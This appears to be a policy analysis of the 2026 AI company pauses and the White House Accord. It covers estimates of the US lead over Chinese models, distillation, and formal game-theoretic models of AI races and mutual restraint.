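No Chinese company signed the Accord, so it probably did not ease any fear American executives had of Chinese competition. If that was their main fear, they would probably have agreed only to measures that would delay them little, which is what they did. But companies that mainly feared one another's lawyers and lobbyists might have signed the same text.

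### What the pauses cost

Release dates are the clearest sign that restraint set these companies back. OpenAI gave up an October launch, and Anthropic's next model will probably come out at least six weeks later than it would have, unless the company makes up some of the time. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

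By his figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A manager who considered only the time lost would therefore worry more about American competitors than Chinese ones.

Financial costs are harder to see. OpenAI acknowledged "significant costs and delays" to its research from the stricter security it introduced in the summer. As one part of this, it estimated that running the models it monitors takes 20 percent more computing power. That expense continues after the pause ends, so comparing the weeks before and during the pause would miss most of it. Scripps News quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models, and he writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Neither statement includes an amount, and chief executives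 have reasons to stress their sacrifices.

Any loss of revenue or users would also appear late. Customers could keep using the models they already paid for during the 11-day halt in training. If the halt reduced OpenAI's sales, it did so months afterward, by making a later model slightly worse or delaying it slightly.

Rank on a capability index has the same delay, because an index usually compares released models. If the best models gain 15 points a year on an index, six weeks of progress would be worth about 1.7 points. A rival's score can easily rise by more than that with a single release, so a company could fall from first place to third after a pause that had little to do with the drop, or stay first despite a pause that set it back considerably.

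### How an event study would work

An *event study* tries to separate the effect of an event from everything else by asking how far an outcome departed from what would otherwise have been expected. For revenue or users, researchers could use the competitors as a guide to what would have happened without the pause:

effect of the pause = change at the paused company − change at its rivals

Suppose two companies of equal size were both growing by 5 percent a month. One pauses and its growth falls to 3 percent, while the other keeps growing at 5 percent. The estimated effect of the pause is a drop of 2 percentage points in the monthly growth rate. Subtracting the rival's change removes effects the two companies shared, such as those of a weak economy or a new chip.

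But the rival may gain the customers that the paused company loses. If the rival's growth rises from 5 to 7 percent as a result, the formula gives a loss of 4 points, twice the real one. Researchers could reduce this error by looking at businesses that buy models from several developers and counting how many switched. The comparison would still assume that the two companies had similar growth trends before the pause, which is doubtful in a market where one good release can change a company's growth for months.

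The pauses of 2026 are poorly suited to such a study. OpenAI stopped because of incidents, which can drive away customers even if a company never pauses, and the formula would count that damage as a cost of restraint. Other launches would also affect the results. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, shortly after the August pause, and Anthropic released updates to its Mythos and Fable models during the autumn. In late September the research pause, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the Accord all fell within ten days, too close together for monthly or even weekly figures to show their separate effects.

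The figures are weak evidence of how the pauses affected revenue. OpenAI was still private during its pauses, so outsiders know its revenue mostly from its own statements and from leaks, which no independent auditor has checked. Anthropic is now a listed company and has to publish accounts, but usually only quarterly. An 11-day pause takes up about an eighth of a quarter, so its effect would have to be very large to stand out.

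Economists often prefer share prices as evidence because they react within minutes. Anthropic's share price rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the delay became public, according to Nolan, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) cites the Financial Times for a rise of 8 percent, to $99. Taken at face value, the rise suggests that investors thought restraint made the company more valuable.

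An event study would first subtract the rise that would have happened without the delay. If shares in AI companies had risen by 3 percent that morning, and Anthropic's normally moved one and a half times as much as the others, the delay would not explain 4.5 of the 7 points. Researchers use months of earlier prices to estimate how a share normally moves, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days. In that time its valuation had fallen from a peak of $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, an average drop of about 7 percent per trading day, so a 7 percent rise was not unusual.

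Investors were also responding to more than the delay. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption, which the company has not confirmed and some experts doubt. Buyers may have believed the rumours, or been relieved when Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. They may also have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead. If that is why the share price rose, the same announcement from a company in third place might have lowered its share price.

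## What a US slowdown would do to the lead over China

People who oppose an American slowdown often assume that each month of it would shorten the lead over China by a month. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage in which Amodei reasons the same way, saying that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows before Chinese projects would pull ahead.

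ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined this assumption in late 2026. It concluded that Chinese developers rely so heavily on American progress that slowing the US would slow them too. The US could therefore regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. If this is right, unilateral restraint would shorten the US lead by well under a month for each month of delay.

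### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The capability gap is the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Since 2023 the gap has averaged 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

Chinese companies have stayed this close with far fewer chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP concludes that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to Epoch's average.

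ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months from following American companies, and compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data far more cheaply. Some ideas also reach them through blog posts, gossip or spies.

### How compute becomes months

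Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, not a fixed extra amount, so the conversion works in doublings:

lead in months = doublings of compute × months per doubling

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's 13 months imply 3.25 months per doubling. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* cites IFP's claim that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months at that rate, so the figures are consistent.

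The value of a doubling comes from the record of past models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) says that IFP based its analysis on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Thirteen months of progress is therefore about 15 points, and each doubling would be worth a little under four points.

All of these inputs are uncertain, including the compute advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the gap between the richest and poorest developers as roughly tenfold. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months instead of 13.

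The number of months a developer needs to make up each doubling of a compute shortfall depends on how fast software improves. Suppose a Chinese developer's chips increase fourfold each year, while better methods cut the compute it needs for a given capability to a third. Together these equal a 12-fold increase in compute each year, which would make up a 16-fold shortfall in about 13 months. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed may be falling tenfold or more each year. At tenfold, the developer would catch up in nine months.

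A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes an even faster rate for followers, which would cut the time to six months. One participant in the discussion thought that rates based on benchmark scores were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Such rates may also include the gains from distillation, so subtracting another 6.5 months for distillation could count those gains twice.

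The evidence on distillation is thin. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model on the outputs of its own R1, the smaller model scored 94 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97, and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72. Epoch found that the compute savings varied enormously between such tests, and guessed that they were "several-fold" across a broad range of skills. If that means threefold, distillation is worth about five months and the predicted gap is eight months. If it means eightfold, the predicted gap is three months. The close match between IFP's 6.5 months and the observed seven is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

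The observed gap is also imprecise. The confidence interval for Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which equals almost a year of progress at the frontier. In a separate comparison covering the period since January 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, trailed closed ones by 8 points, or by four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. Both estimates can be correct because companies release models in bursts. A follower that matches a score soon after a big jump looks much closer in months than in points.

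### Giving up compute or methods

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the US limits what developers can use to build models, such as compute or AI systems that automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the US would lose a substantial part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

If a law made American developers halve their compute while Chinese developers carried on as before, the US compute advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold. That is one doubling, so the lead from compute alone would fall by 3.25 months. The effect on the lead that remains after distillation depends on whether distillation shortens the lead by a fixed number of months or by a fixed share. IFP's estimate fits both assumptions at the current level of compute, but they give different leads once the US cuts back. The leads below are in months.

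| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16-fold (now)** | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| **Eightfold (compute halved)** | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| **Fourfold (compute cut to a quarter)** | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

Halving American compute would therefore shorten the lead by between 1.6 and 3.25 months. When the gap is small, it seems better to assume that copying closes a fixed share of it, because a model nearly as good as its teacher has little left to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If copying does close a fixed share of the gap, the US could give up three-quarters of its compute and still keep half its lead.

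How long the limit lasts matters as much as its size. The table covers a single cut, after which compute on both sides grows at the same rate. If the law instead froze American compute while Chinese compute doubled every year, the US would lose another 1.6 to 3.25 months of lead each year. Even if that loss seemed acceptable in the first year, the freeze could eliminate the whole lead by the third or fourth.

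Chinese companies could also rent the chips that American developers gave up. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of next year, much of it rented in Malaysia and Singapore. If Chinese companies doubled their compute by renting the spare chips, the US would lose as much of its lead again as it did by halving its own compute. A limit on American compute would therefore work much better alongside controls on renting, which the US Commerce Department tightened in autumn 2026.

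The effect of restricting research methods is harder to estimate in months. Epoch thought in April that the gains from using AI to speed up AI research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but would probably grow and could widen the lead of companies that can run more of the best models. A ban on such research would reduce the US lead little at first and possibly a great deal later. People who worry most about self-improving AI would want the ban because the benefit of slowing that research would grow along with the loss of lead.

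### Holding finished models back

In the other form of restraint that ChinaTalk considers, American companies test each finished model for longer before releasing it, while their capabilities keep growing as fast as before. Until a model is released, Chinese developers can't distil it and have fewer hints about what works.

ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead is about two months longer than Epoch measures, because Epoch dates models by public release, and American companies tend to keep finished models internal for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An American model finished in month 0 would then come out in month 2, and a Chinese model of the same quality in month 9.

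Suppose a rule adds six months of testing, moving the American release to month 8. If the Chinese developer needs the released model, its usual seven-month lag would put its own model in month 15. But IFP's estimate suggests it could finish by month 13 with its own compute, so month 13 is the later limit. If it doesn't need the American release, it still finishes in month 9.

| | No extra delay | Six-month delay, Chinese developer needs the release | Six-month delay, Chinese developer doesn't need it |
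|---|---|---|---|
| **American model finished** | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| **American model released** | Month 2 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| **Equal Chinese model released** | Month 9 | Month 13 | Month 9 |
| **Lead in finished models** | 9 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| **Lead in released models** | 7 months | 5 months | 1 month |

The lead in finished models stays the same or grows, while the lead in released models shrinks. An official who follows public rankings would see China catching up and might blame the testing rule for losing a lead that the US still had in finished models. Finished models matter more to a government worried about military uses, provided it can use them before release, while released models matter more to American companies selling abroad.

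The same reasoning applies to the 90-day review that Trump rejected in May. The review would have shortened the lead in released models by at most three months, and not at all if Chinese developers depended fully on American releases. The lead in finished models would have stayed the same or grown by up to three months.

The example leaves out the effect of a delay on revenue. A company that can't sell its best model earns less and can buy fewer chips, so a long enough delay would eventually slow development too. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that the lost sales would all go to Chinese competitors. Delays would do less to hold China back if staff or trusted partners leaked the models' methods, or if spies stole the models themselves.

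### Blocking distillation

American companies are trying to stop distillation whether or not anyone slows down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that collect outputs in bulk. Anthropic claims early evidence shows that distillers now obtain 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says testers trying to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time before its changes and less than 1 percent of the time afterwards. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

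If the defences against distillation hold, the lag of Chinese models could grow towards the 13 months expected from compute alone. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The US could then make a larger cut in compute and still stay ahead, because it would start from a longer lead. But delaying releases would no longer widen the lead much, since Chinese developers would already be learning little from the released models.

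Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude, where some sellers also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Hiding the model's reasoning helps least in programming, because customers can still see the edits the model makes and the tests it runs. A Chinese developer can copy those actions and check the resulting code. Programming is also the field in which Chinese companies have distilled most, and the one most useful for automating AI research.

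For The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. That spread makes distillation harder to stop. However, Reuters says distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

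### Without a leader to follow

The release example assumes that a Chinese developer cut off from American models relies on its own compute and uses it no better than before. But losing access might make the developer more inventive. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake Claude. The Information attributed the ban to fear of angering the White House. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it kept imitating.

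Distillation is also optional for some companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that divisions of large technology companies need it less than independent developers, because they can train on data from the parent company's other businesses. The article noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies doing it. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, so at least one large company evidently found distillation worthwhile.

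Epoch sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find new methods faster. Such developers have strong incentives to save compute, and DeepSeek has produced important ideas for doing so. But testing ideas also takes compute, and American companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. They can also adopt whatever Chinese developers publish, so new Chinese methods would help both sides, though a developer that kept its methods secret would keep more of the advantage.

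This objection matters most for a long slowdown. If Chinese companies lost access to American models for six months, they would have little time to reorganise their research. Over several years they could build the data and training systems they now lack, and estimates based on their past dependence would become steadily less reliable.

### Larger and smaller gaps

Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall between three and nine months. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* gives six to eight months and says China increasingly depends on American technology even to stay that close. Hindustan Times gives three to six months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat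 as models may fall behind* reported that chip controls and defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

Some headline figures suggest there is hardly any gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. That percentage compares ratings on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Heffernan gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. If Arena's scale works like a chess rating, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

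The percentage means very little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. People choosing between everyday answers may also miss differences that matter in long programming tasks or cyberattacks.

The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports another percentage, Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap, which had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on its scale rise.

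A single model release can quickly change how large the US lead appears. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead. But Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Both results can be right, since China can catch up in one skill and remain well behind in another. An official worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the cyber assessment.

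If the smallest estimates of the US lead are right, the 1.6 to 3.25 months lost by halving compute could be most of it. The argument that the follower depends on the leader would still apply, though, so the US would not necessarily fall behind by the full length of a slowdown.

### Asking officials for a number

David Sacks said in August 2025 that the US was "maybe three to six months ahead" (Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*). In a later remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, he put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Both figures are close to independent estimates. So if he overestimates what the US would lose through restraint, he is probably overestimating how much of the lead a rule would use up, which he has not quantified.

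Researchers could ask officials for one. They would describe a specific rule, ask how many months of lead it would cost, and compare the answers with these ranges:

| Rule for all leading American developers | Month-for-month assumption | Range from the estimates above |
|---|---|---|
| **90-day hold, lead in released models** | 3 months lost | 0 to 3 months lost |
| **90-day hold, lead in finished models** | 3 months lost | 0 to 3 months gained |
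| **Compute halved once** | No direct equivalent | 1.6 to 3.25 months lost |

The question has to specify whether it means the public lead or the lead in finished models, because someone could correctly expect a 90-day hold to reduce only the first. An official who expected the hold to reduce either lead by six months would be well outside the range. That would be evidence, but not proof, that she overestimates the loss. She might know of thefts that the public doesn't, or expect China to respond by increasing its effort, which the calculations treat as constant.

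Researchers should also ask how large the respondent thinks the current lead is. Losing two months matters much more to someone who believes the US is three months ahead than to someone who believes it is nine months ahead, because with a smaller lead the loss is more likely to let China overtake the US.

Finally, they should ask how large a lead would make the rule acceptable. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. A new estimate that puts China 13 months behind instead of seven is unlikely to change the mind of an official who can't name a sufficient lead.

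## Models of the race: when one side's restraint fails and when both sides slow down

The estimates of how a slowdown would affect the US lead assume that China's effort stays fixed. In formal models of AI races, each side chooses its speed with the other in mind, so the models can show when restraint by one side leads the other to slow down, carry on or speed up. Nobody has fitted these models to the decisions of real companies or governments, but they are useful for working out which beliefs about the rival, the prize and the danger make restraint look disadvantageous.

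### The first race model

Most later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster. A team that takes less care therefore improves its own chance of winning but makes disaster more likely for everyone.

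How far the teams go in taking shortcuts depends on how close they are in capability, how much each would hate to see another win, and what they know about one another. Knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, according to the summary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). A team that knows it is level with its rival can see how much a small shortcut would help.

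In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its level of care once, so no team can react to what another does. They also assumed that a team never loses more from a disaster than it would have gained from victory. Some 2026 models keep both assumptions and others drop one, and their conclusions about restraint differ considerably.

### Three companies that cannot respond to one another

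*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, and it keeps that share fixed until the end.

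The *prize* is the extra value that goes to whichever company ends up as market leader. Gan sets it at three times the value each company would have anyway if there were no catastrophe. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company one year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a one in three chance if all three were level.

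The *shared hazard* is the danger that any one company's AI causes a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three companies. A company that speeds up considers only its own loss, which is a third of the industry's.

The *value of a month* is how much one more month of delay reduces the total danger by giving safety researchers longer to work before each new level of capability. At racing speed, it is 8.3 percent. The companies have a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at that speed, and a month's delay would raise it to about 27 percent.

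A company accepts another month of delay only if the value of the month is at least as large as a hurdle:

hurdle when racing = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent. Under a rule that binds all three companies, none gets a head start and the calculation includes the whole industry's loss, so the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25 percent.

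| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No reward for arriving early** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Best common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 0.06 percent is less extreme than it looks, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. After 69 months, the companies have almost 3,000 times as much as they started with.

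In the race, companies compete for the prize and disregard the losses they impose on each other; under the common rule, they do neither. To estimate how much of the difference in catastrophe risk comes from the competition, Gan removes these two factors one at a time. The estimate depends heavily on which one Gan removes first.

| Assumed risk at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
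|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| **25%** | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger effectively gives triple weight to every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Measuring the difference in months also changes the shares. If the contest is removed first, the takeoff lengthens from 18 to 55 months, which is 37 of the 51 months between racing and the common rule, or 73 percent.

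These figures are not estimates of what real companies would do. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. He therefore attributes to the contest all the haste that the other parts of the model can't explain.

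If real companies hurry because they think AI is fairly safe, this method would wrongly attribute their haste to competition. Gan's own checks show that if development at full speed carried a risk below about 12 percent, companies would devote more than half of their computing power to capability even with no reward for arriving first. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. An executive who shared the researchers' view might hurry even if there were no competition, despite talking constantly about rivals.

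Adding companies makes the race faster. If the strength of the contest stays the same, two companies would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability, three would spend 50 percent, and four would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows. According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly shows that splitting a fixed total of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

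### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan also works out what happens when one company commits to a lower share and the other two respond as best they can.

| Restrained company's share | Each rival's share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if the same rule binds all | Part of the rule's benefit achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
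| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals start at 50 percent and slow down in every row. With one competitor almost out of the contest, each rival is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. But they slow down only modestly. In the first row, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if they had stayed at 50 percent, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points of improvement.

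Rivals can also respond to restraint by speeding up. When one company slows slightly and all of them start level, the others slow down too only if

Π / B > N × (N − 2)

Π is the prize, and B is the value each company keeps without it. Gan's example has three companies and a prize of three times B, so both sides of the inequality equal 3, and a very small act of restraint would produce no response. With four companies, the prize would have to exceed eight times B.

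With two competitors, the right side of the condition is zero, so a prize of any size is enough to make the rival slow down. Gan derived the condition for companies that start out even, so it's a poor guide to how strongly China would respond to American restraint. But it shows that competition alone doesn't imply that a rival will exploit restraint by speeding up.

The restrained company still ends up worse off. Gan calculates a company's payoff by multiplying the chance of avoiding catastrophe, a discount for delay, and the value the company can expect to have. In the first row of the table, the restrained company's chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent, and its payoff falls by about a fifth even though it is much more likely to survive. If all three companies held back equally, each one's payoff would more than triple.

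Gan also concludes from the model that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Even if the Accord led every company to raise its spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, they would put the rest into capability. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. This calculation covers only how much safety work companies do, and leaves out the possibility that an outside auditor finds a problem serious enough to stop a release.

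### Two companies that watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Each company's speed ranges from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A company's *capability* is its total past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two companies' capabilities.

The *safety threshold* is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady speed g, which is slower than the frontier moves in a race. The *hazard* is the risk of disaster per unit of time. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold and positive above it, and it may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. *Pacing*, in this model, means advancing at speed g so that the frontier stays on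 the threshold.

A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability increases, with α larger than β. For simplicity, suppose the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. Two comparisons then determine what the companies can do.

If both companies race instead of pacing, each gains α from its own extra progress and loses β to its rival's. The net gain is (1 − g) × (α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, both companies prefer racing together to pacing together. Racing is then the only outcome, because neither can rely on the other to pace when a company that races alone does at least as well as it would if both raced.

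The other comparison concerns a company whose rival will race whatever happens. The company gives up (1 − g) × α by slowing down. If the hazard is higher than this, a company that is ahead still gains from slowing for a while, because it has a period of safety before the rival catches up. A race in which both always go at full speed is then unstable, and pacing is the only stable outcome left.

When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, each company paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 0.3 would then force a race, 0.9 would allow either outcome, and 1.2 would leave only pacing.

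The cutoffs are also the clearest theoretical support for the idea that rivalry can sustain mutual restraint. β measures how much one side's progress hurts the other, which is one way to define the intensity of a rivalry. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1, so a hazard of 0.3 that forced a race at the lower β allows pacing at the higher one. When each side's progress mostly takes profit from the other, both gain little by racing together, so they give up less by stopping.

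More intense rivalry doesn't make a race less possible, however. It widens the range in which the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other, and mistrust could still lead both to race. Fudenberg and Koh also show how the threat of a race can keep both sides pacing. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks away. At moderate levels of hazard, this works whenever both would rather pace together than race together.

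Pacing may also come too late. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies that maximise profit, though they think it might also apply to the US and China. A government would care about deaths and lost territory as well as income. In their model, pacing is easier to sustain when the players care about losses to society.

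### Progress that the rival cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. In a second version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's progress stays hidden, and earns nothing, until it releases the model after a fixed lag. A company that races in secret can therefore build a lead throughout the lag, before its rival can respond. The rival may race as soon as it finds out, but it can't undo the head start.

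Racing remains possible at any lag. Regardless of lag, pacing is impossible when the hazard is low and possible when it is high. In between, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the discount rate they use and a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing can last is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Companies that see only moderate danger in racing therefore need to learn of each other's progress much sooner than companies that see high danger.

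The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted could therefore do more than catch safety problems. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, evaluators who could tell competitors how far a company's internal models have advanced would shorten the lag. A long government review before release could lengthen it. If a 90-day review kept a finished model secret from rivals for three more months, it would allow more time for testing but make mutual pacing harder to sustain. Sharing basic facts about the model's capabilities during the review would avoid this.

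The result also qualifies the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams can know too much about each other. In that model, a team could use information about its rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Here it can also use the information to respond to a broken promise, so the risk of being caught discourages cheating.

### Why the models disagree

The payoffs from the start of this report show how much depends on whether a country can observe its rival and respond. Under high rivalry, the US received 60 if both countries held back, 70 if it raced alone and 50 if both raced. In a single round, this was a prisoner's dilemma, so racing was better for the US whatever its rival did.

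Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which AGI may or may not arrive in any given round. Suppose that each round lasts a year, that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in it, and that both countries see at the end of the year what the other did. They agree to hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. If the US cheats, it gets 70 only if AGI arrives that year, and otherwise it faces a race worth 50. Leaving aside any profits before AGI, cheating is worth

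0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52

which is less than the 60 from keeping the agreement. Mutual restraint can now hold although none of the payoffs has changed. If the chance of AGI arriving within the year were above 50 percent, cheating would pay again. An official who expects AGI very soon therefore has less reason to trust an agreement, as does one who thinks it would take several years to discover that China was cheating.

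The three companies in Gan's model can't use such a threat because each chooses its speed only once. The only remedy he finds is to change all the companies' incentives together, for example with a binding rule. He shows that publishing all research findings immediately and in full would also work, since no company could get ahead, but he adds that the findings would reach foreign rivals too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so they can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator.

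The models also differ in who creates the danger. In Gan's model, each company adds its own share, so one of three companies can remove about a third of the danger by nearly stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the frontier, so restraint by the leading company can remove all of it until its rival catches up, while restraint by the company behind removes none. The United States is ahead, so in their model its restraint would do more for safety than equal restraint by China.

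Neither set of assumptions fits the real situation perfectly. Companies and governments see rivals' released models and can change their plans, so it is unrealistic to assume that they choose once for several years. But they see much less of what happens inside foreign data centres than Fudenberg and Koh's basic model assumes. The version with hidden progress seems closest to relations between the US and China, provided the lag is long.

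### Two countries and the price of inspection

In a companion paper, Gan gives countries some ability to observe and respond, and mutual restraint becomes possible there too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. When the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. Gan calculated from them that 81 percent of the follower's early progress would have to come from the leader's ideas, so the percentage isn't independent evidence of how much China copies.

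In this model, a pause of up to a year by the leader alone is almost as good for safety as a joint pause of the same length, provided safety research continues. But this result depends on whether the danger ends in both countries when one of them completes its takeoff.

| | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Both countries race** | 80% | 99% |
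| **Leader alone pauses for 12 months** | 29% | 94% |
| **Both pause for 12 months** | 27% | not reported |
| **Both pause for 24 months** | 7% | 79% |

After pausing alone for 12 months, the leader has used up its lead, and a longer pause would let the follower overtake it. A joint pause can continue past that point, but each country could gain by cheating. In Gan's illustration, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances in secret and succeeds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

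If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time for the other country to restart its own, a government that cheats can expect a payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspectors who would miss about two out of three secret programmes could therefore deter a government with these payoffs, but they would not reassure a rival that fears the government's payoffs are different.

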